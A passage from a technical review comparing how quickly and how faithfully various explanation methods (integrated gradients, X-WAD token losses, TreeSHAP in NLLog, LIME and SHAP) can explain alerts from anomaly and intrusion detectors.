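ShapPFN's explanations can't go out of date, because there is no separate explainer to update when the predictor changes. But it explains only its own predictions, so a bank would have to replace its existing LSTM to use it. Sena and Azevedo also tested ShapPFN on small tables of ordinary features, not on sequences. Its area under the ROC curve, averaged over all the classification datasets, was 0.848, which matched a similar model without explanations but was below the 0.872 of the leading model of the same type.

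### Gradient methods

Gradient methods are fast because one backward pass through a network gives the slope of the score with respect to every input cell. Integrated gradients with 50 points on the line between the window and its reference needs 50 forward and 50 backward passes whether the window has 69 cells or 690, though each pass is slower for a longer window. This is why integrated gradients took under a millisecond in the intrusion-detection audit, while LIME and SHAP took 65 milliseconds or more.

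To use integrated gradients, the engineer needs access to the network and has to choose a reference window. The score must also change smoothly. Stiller and colleagues point out that the method gives zero attribution when the output is constant except for sudden jumps, so an engineer should explain the anomaly score rather than the yes-or-no alert. Log keys and other categories have no gradient, but software can compute gradients with respect to the vectors that represent them inside the network. The accuracy of these explanations varies widely between published deletion tests.

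### Scores the detector has already computed

The cheapest explanation uses the numbers that make up the anomaly score. X-WAD, by Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin (2026), in *X-WAD*, does this for web requests. A language model trained on normal requests gives a probability to each token, a word or fragment of a word, and the anomaly score is the average of the tokens' losses:

$$s=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i,\qquad \ell_i=-\ln p_i.$$

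X-WAD colours each token by its probability, darkest for the least likely. In a request with three tokens of probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.001, the losses would be 0.11, 0.69 and 6.91, so the third token would account for about 90% of the score. The colouring needs no further model runs, and the losses add up exactly to $N$ times the score.

Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin use two models. One reads from left to right and needs one pass per request. The other reconstructs hidden tokens from the text on both sides and needs five passes, hiding every fifth token each time, but the detector needs those passes anyway to compute the score.

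In one example, the colours highlighted `../../etc/passwd`, an attempt to reach a protected file, in a header that normally holds the address of the previous page. The colours also helped the researchers debug the detector by finding attack requests that a popular dataset had labelled as normal. These requests were in the training data, so the detector had learned to accept attacks of those kinds.

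Like DeepLog's own output, X-WAD's colours don't show which earlier tokens made a token improbable. A left-to-right model may also assign a low probability to the first part of an attack but a higher one to the rest, because the rest is a likely continuation. Most of the colour would then appear at the start. LIME or SHAP could test the effect of the earlier tokens, but this would require more model runs. The token losses may well be enough for an analyst who only needs to find the strange part of a long request.

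### Trees instead of a deep sequence model

TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, computes exact Shapley values without trying every coalition. It follows the branches of each tree and tracks how many coalitions would reach each leaf. Franco de la Peña and colleagues list it, along with DeepSHAP for neural networks, among the methods that save time by using a model's structure.

Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) designed the log detector NLLog around this advantage. NLLog rewrites each log line as a short sentence stating who did what and how severe it was. A small language model turns each sentence into 384 numbers, and NLLog averages these over the session, giving more weight to sentences with rare words. A classifier made of decision trees then takes this average as input.

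On a 32-core processor without a graphics card, the median time per session was 9.9 milliseconds. The language model took 8.5 milliseconds, the classifier 1.0 and TreeSHAP 0.2. TreeSHAP's computation grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of their depth. For 300 trees of depth six, it takes roughly 700,000 elementary steps, while a direct calculation would involve $2^{384}$ coalitions.

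The saving depends on discarding the order of events. A password change followed by a login and a transfer gives the same average as the three events in reverse, so NLLog can't detect an attack that differs from normal behaviour only in the order of its events. Ndichu and colleagues exclude such attacks from NLLog's scope and recommend running it alongside a detector that reads sequences. The classifier also needs labelled examples of anomalies.

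TreeSHAP gives exact Shapley values for the 384 numbers, which no analyst can read. NLLog divides each number's Shapley value among the log lines in proportion to what each line contributed to the average. This can go wrong when the lines' values nearly cancel. Suppose two equally weighted lines have values of 5 and −4.9 for one of the numbers, so their average is 0.05. The first line then gets 50 times that number's Shapley value and the second gets −49 times. Ndichu and colleagues therefore use the results only to rank lines and don't present them as the lines' Shapley values.

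### Explaining fewer windows

Most windows need no explanation. At 5 seconds each, explaining every SWaT window would take 5 days of computing for each day of data. With the threshold that Fung and colleagues used, about 43 normal windows a day raise an alert, and explaining those would take under 4 minutes.

During an attack, an engineer can reduce computation further by treating consecutive alerts as one event, because neighbouring windows overlap so much that explaining each one adds little. The system could explain the first alert immediately and then one every 30 seconds, so the 420 alerts of the seven-minute attack would need only 14 or 15 explanations. The later explanations are useful because the responsible sensor sometimes reaches the top of the list only after the first alert. If a backlog builds up, explaining the newest alert first keeps the operator's information current.

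A system can also give a quick explanation first and a fuller one later. Psychoula and colleagues suggest LIME for live fraud prevention, with SHAP afterwards for regulatory compliance and for checking the model. LIME is a doubtful choice for the first step with a neural network, since SHAP with 600 rows took only 2 seconds longer in their tests. They report no LIME time for an autoencoder. The detector's own errors or a gradient method would give a quicker first explanation where they are available.

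An explanation computed later is useful only if it explains the detector's original decision. The system should therefore save the alert's window, the version of the detector that scored it, the background set and the random seed. Otherwise someone might explain an alert from March using the June version of the detector.

The two explanations may also differ. Psychoula and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP gave similar top features for one transaction but in different orders. An operator who has already sent someone to inspect the first sensor listed in the quick explanation needs to know that the order was provisional.

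### Does a person need an answer in milliseconds?

Some explanations go to a program and must arrive by a strict deadline. In the mobile network that Basaran and Dressler study, a controller makes decisions on a cycle of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. It uses the confidence score from fastSHAP-C when deciding whether to move a phone to another cell, so a score that takes 20 seconds arrives too late to use.

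A person who reads a list of sensors works more slowly. Franco de la Peña and colleagues argue that delays in industrial plants can endanger staff, which is a good reason to raise the alert and trigger any automatic shutdown immediately. Neither step has to wait for an explanation. In the AIT504 attack, the detector took more than 100 seconds to raise its alert, so spending another 20 seconds on an explanation would increase the total by less than a fifth. Mishra and colleagues describe a blast furnace whose cycles last several hours, and even a few minutes' wait for an explanation would probably be acceptable there.

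Throughput can be a problem even when the delay for each alert is acceptable. One of the datasets that Ndichu and colleagues use contains 2.65 million intrusion alerts. Explaining them one at a time, at 5 seconds each, would take about five months on one machine, so a security team with that many alerts needs either a much faster method or a way to group them.

With fewer alerts, the system has time to improve an explanation before anyone reads it. If an operator typically opens an alert after 20 seconds and one explanation takes 4, the system can run five with different random seeds and mark the sensors that stay near the top in all of them. Faster methods allow more coalitions or more repeated runs in the same 20 seconds. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, explanations made people more confident without making their decisions more accurate, so a rushed and noisy list could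 do more harm than a short wait.
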